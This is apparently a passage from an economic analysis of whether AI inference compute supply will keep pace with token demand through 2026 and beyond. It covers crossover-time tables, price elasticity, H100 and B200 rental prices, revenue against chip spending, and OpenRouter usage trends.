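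An estimate based on energy puts capacity much closer to demand. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that the 326 terawatt-hours projected for AI in the United States in 2028 could support 6.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> tokens a year, or 21 billion per second. That is less than twice the world's count for mid-2026. The calculation implies about 1.8 joules per token. Counting input tokens, the one-gigawatt cluster would use about 0.1 joules per token on short requests with a model the size of Kimi, and 0.8 with a model ten times as large. The paper's estimate is therefore probably too low unless most tokens come from very large models.

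### When demand would overtake supply

If supply and demand each grow at a constant rate, the time until they meet is:

years = ln(starting supply / starting demand) / ln(demand growth / supply growth)

The table starts at the beginning of 2026 with a ratio of either 6 (the short-request case with the deductions) or 36 (the same case without them). Supply then grows either 3.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for a fixed model, or 4.6-fold a year, the recent growth in capacity for agent workloads.

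| Demand growth per year | Supply 3.4×, starting ratio 6 | Supply 3.4×, starting ratio 36 | Supply 4.6×, starting ratio 6 | Supply 4.6×, starting ratio 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14× (world, mid-2026) | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 6.7× (Google, all products) | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 4.8 years | 9.5 years |
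| 4.6× (Google, developer traffic) | 5.9 years | 11.9 years | Never | Never |

With tenfold growth, demand overtakes supply between the second half of 2027 and the middle of 2030. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that a shortage was near and might already have begun. With the corrected units, the shortage comes later, although long new prompts, with a starting ratio of about 2, would reach the limit within a year.

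The growth rate of demand matters more than the starting ratio, but the right rate is hard to choose. The supply rates assume a fixed model, while the token counts combine all models. When customers move to a smaller model, they can buy many more tokens without using more chips. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and calls its measures of demand imperfect.

*The State of the AI Economy*, another summary of Exponential View's work, puts the industry's revenue growth at around 35% a quarter, or 3.3-fold a year, which is almost the same as the growth in supply. Revenue has grown much more slowly than token use because the average price per token has fallen. On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, but spending grew only 8.4-fold. If revenue tracks chip use more closely than token counts do, demand may not be catching up with supply.

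### How prices close the gap

The crossover dates assume that demand for tokens doesn't depend on their price, but in a market it does. If customers want more tokens than the chips can produce, providers can raise prices, limit use or steer people to smaller models. If customers want fewer, prices fall or chips stand idle. A forecast shortage or surplus would therefore show up mainly in prices and in which models people use.

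Exponential View estimates that a 10% price cut raises token use by 12% to 18%, an elasticity of 1.2 to 1.8. If that elasticity stays constant and customers want twice as many tokens as the chips can produce, prices would have to rise by 47% to 78% to bring demand down to supply. If the chips can instead produce twice as many tokens as customers want, prices would have to fall by 32% to 44% to sell them all. Revenue would then be only 12% to 36% higher than if capacity had matched demand, while companies would have to pay for twice the capacity.

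The true elasticity may be lower. Business Engineer supports the estimate with Google's growth between 2024 and 2025, when its tokens rose 50-fold while prices fell 97%. Even if the price cuts caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be only about 1.1. Models also improved, so price alone must have had a smaller effect. An elasticity below 1 would mean that price cuts reduce total revenue, so companies could fill their chips only by earning less.

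### The case for a shortage

Providers already limit use. Anthropic lowers its quotas at busy hours, and Rijo reports that on 9 October 2026 Google removed two of the three Gemini models available to free accounts, leaving only the lightest. Gemini 4 Argon, released four days later, is available to consumers only on paid plans. Google gave no reason for the change to free accounts. It could have been short of chips or wanted more people to pay.

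Agents could also raise demand very quickly. Business Engineer estimates that a conversation about code uses about 3,400 tokens and a coding task done by an agent uses 4.17 million, roughly 1,200 times as many. If one conversation in 1,200 became an agent task, total tokens would roughly double. Much of the increase is input that agents reread from cache. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) links this rereading to the worsening shortage of memory chips.

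Chip rental prices are better evidence of scarcity than token counts because they show what companies will pay for capacity. According to Business Engineer, the price of a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour in mid-2025, amid fears of overbuilding, and recovered to $2.40 by mid-2026. Older chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so the 41% rise suggests demand had caught up with supply.

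Token prices also held fairly steady in the first half of 2026. The data company YipitData found that effective prices for API services fell only 6% from January to the end of May, after much larger falls in late 2025. The FinOps Foundation argues that the tokens companies buy are not getting cheaper, because their work requires better models.

By summer, rental prices for the H100 and the newer B200 had diverged. In Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations*, which uses prices derived from trading on the prediction market Kalshi, the H100's price fell 41% from its May peak, then rose 20% from its June low, leaving it about 29% below the peak. The B200 rose above its own May peak, to about $6.17 an hour. This pattern fits a shortage of the chips best suited to large models better than a general shortage of computing.

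### The case for a glut

Li and Bye calculated that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could produce between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion in annual revenue if 20% of their computing power served paying customers at current prices. The revenue of leading model developers has been growing fivefold a year, and on that trend it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The developers would sell only 19% to 38% of the capacity set aside for customers, unless they cut prices or demand grew faster.

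Li and Bye call the 20% share conservative. OpenAI devoted about half of its computing to inference in 2025, and that share would imply revenue of $6.5 trillion to $13 trillion. But companies can use unsold capacity for research and training, so weak sales would not necessarily leave chips idle.

The assumption that prices stay at current levels matters more. A commenter on the article objected that API prices have been halving every quarter. If that continued for the five quarters from October 2026 to the end of 2027, implied revenue would fall to between $80 billion and $170 billion, far below the trend. But that rate is close to the one Roodman found for a fixed level of capability, and customers usually move to better models. If the average price paid per token fell 17% a year, as in the study of AI capital described earlier, implied revenue would still be $2.1 trillion to $4.2 trillion.

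A glut in this sense could occur even while demand grows. Revenue could grow fivefold a year, faster than any company of comparable size has ever grown, and still be less than the chips could generate at today's prices.

Companies are also spending much more on chips than customers spend on AI. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, DeLong compares $30 billion of customer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 with nearly $100 billion paid to Nvidia and other chip designers. The comparison makes the industry look worse than it is, because companies earn money from a chip for several years. At 35% growth a quarter, revenue would reach $100 billion a quarter in about a year, although chip spending would also have grown by then.

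Accountants handle this by spreading the cost of a chip over its working life. On that basis, the AI revenue of the large cloud companies and specialist data-centre operators exceeded depreciation by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Business Engineer. But depreciation leaves out electricity and other running costs, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion to build. Spread evenly over six years, the construction cost is $6.3 billion a year, so running costs add about 14% and use up most of the margin.

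Business Engineer's figures assume that chips last six years, and extending this to eight would raise the margin from 19% to 36%. Eight-year-old Nvidia T4 chips are still rented out. But a glut would probably shorten the useful life of older chips, since operators would assign work to their newest and most efficient systems first.

### Evidence since October 2026

Token volumes have kept growing quickly. Google's developer traffic rose 40% in the third quarter, and EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's total rose 37% from September to October. At 40% a quarter, traffic would grow 3.8-fold a year, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's figure of 3.4-fold for supply.

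The largest buyers of computing have not cut back. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, to $30.7 billion. Its parent company, Alphabet, has $1.08 trillion in commitments that extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

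Investors were less confident. 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), a Chinese financial report, says that Alphabet's revenue and free cash flow missed forecasts in the same quarter, and its shares fell almost 10% in after-hours trading as it planned still higher capital spending. Their reaction shows concern about whether the investment will pay off, but not that any chips are idle.

Customers seem to be choosing cheaper models to save money. Citadel Securities (2026) saw signs of this in June, when an index of spending on language models declined. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. This is weak evidence of spare capacity, because OpenAI could also afford such a cut if the model had become much cheaper to serve.

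On OpenRouter, models with public weights handled 31% of tokens in early December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026, although closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Tokens used by agents cost an average of $1.00 per million in early January and $0.12 in the week of 9 November. Since early October, weekly spending has not kept up with token growth, and OpenRouter suggests that businesses may have started to manage their AI costs more carefully.

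OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most buyers, so spending elsewhere may be holding up better. But a serious shortage should have raised token prices for them too, at least for comparable models. The figures since October are consistent with a market where the best models and newest chips are scarce while cheaper models account for most of the growth in tokens.
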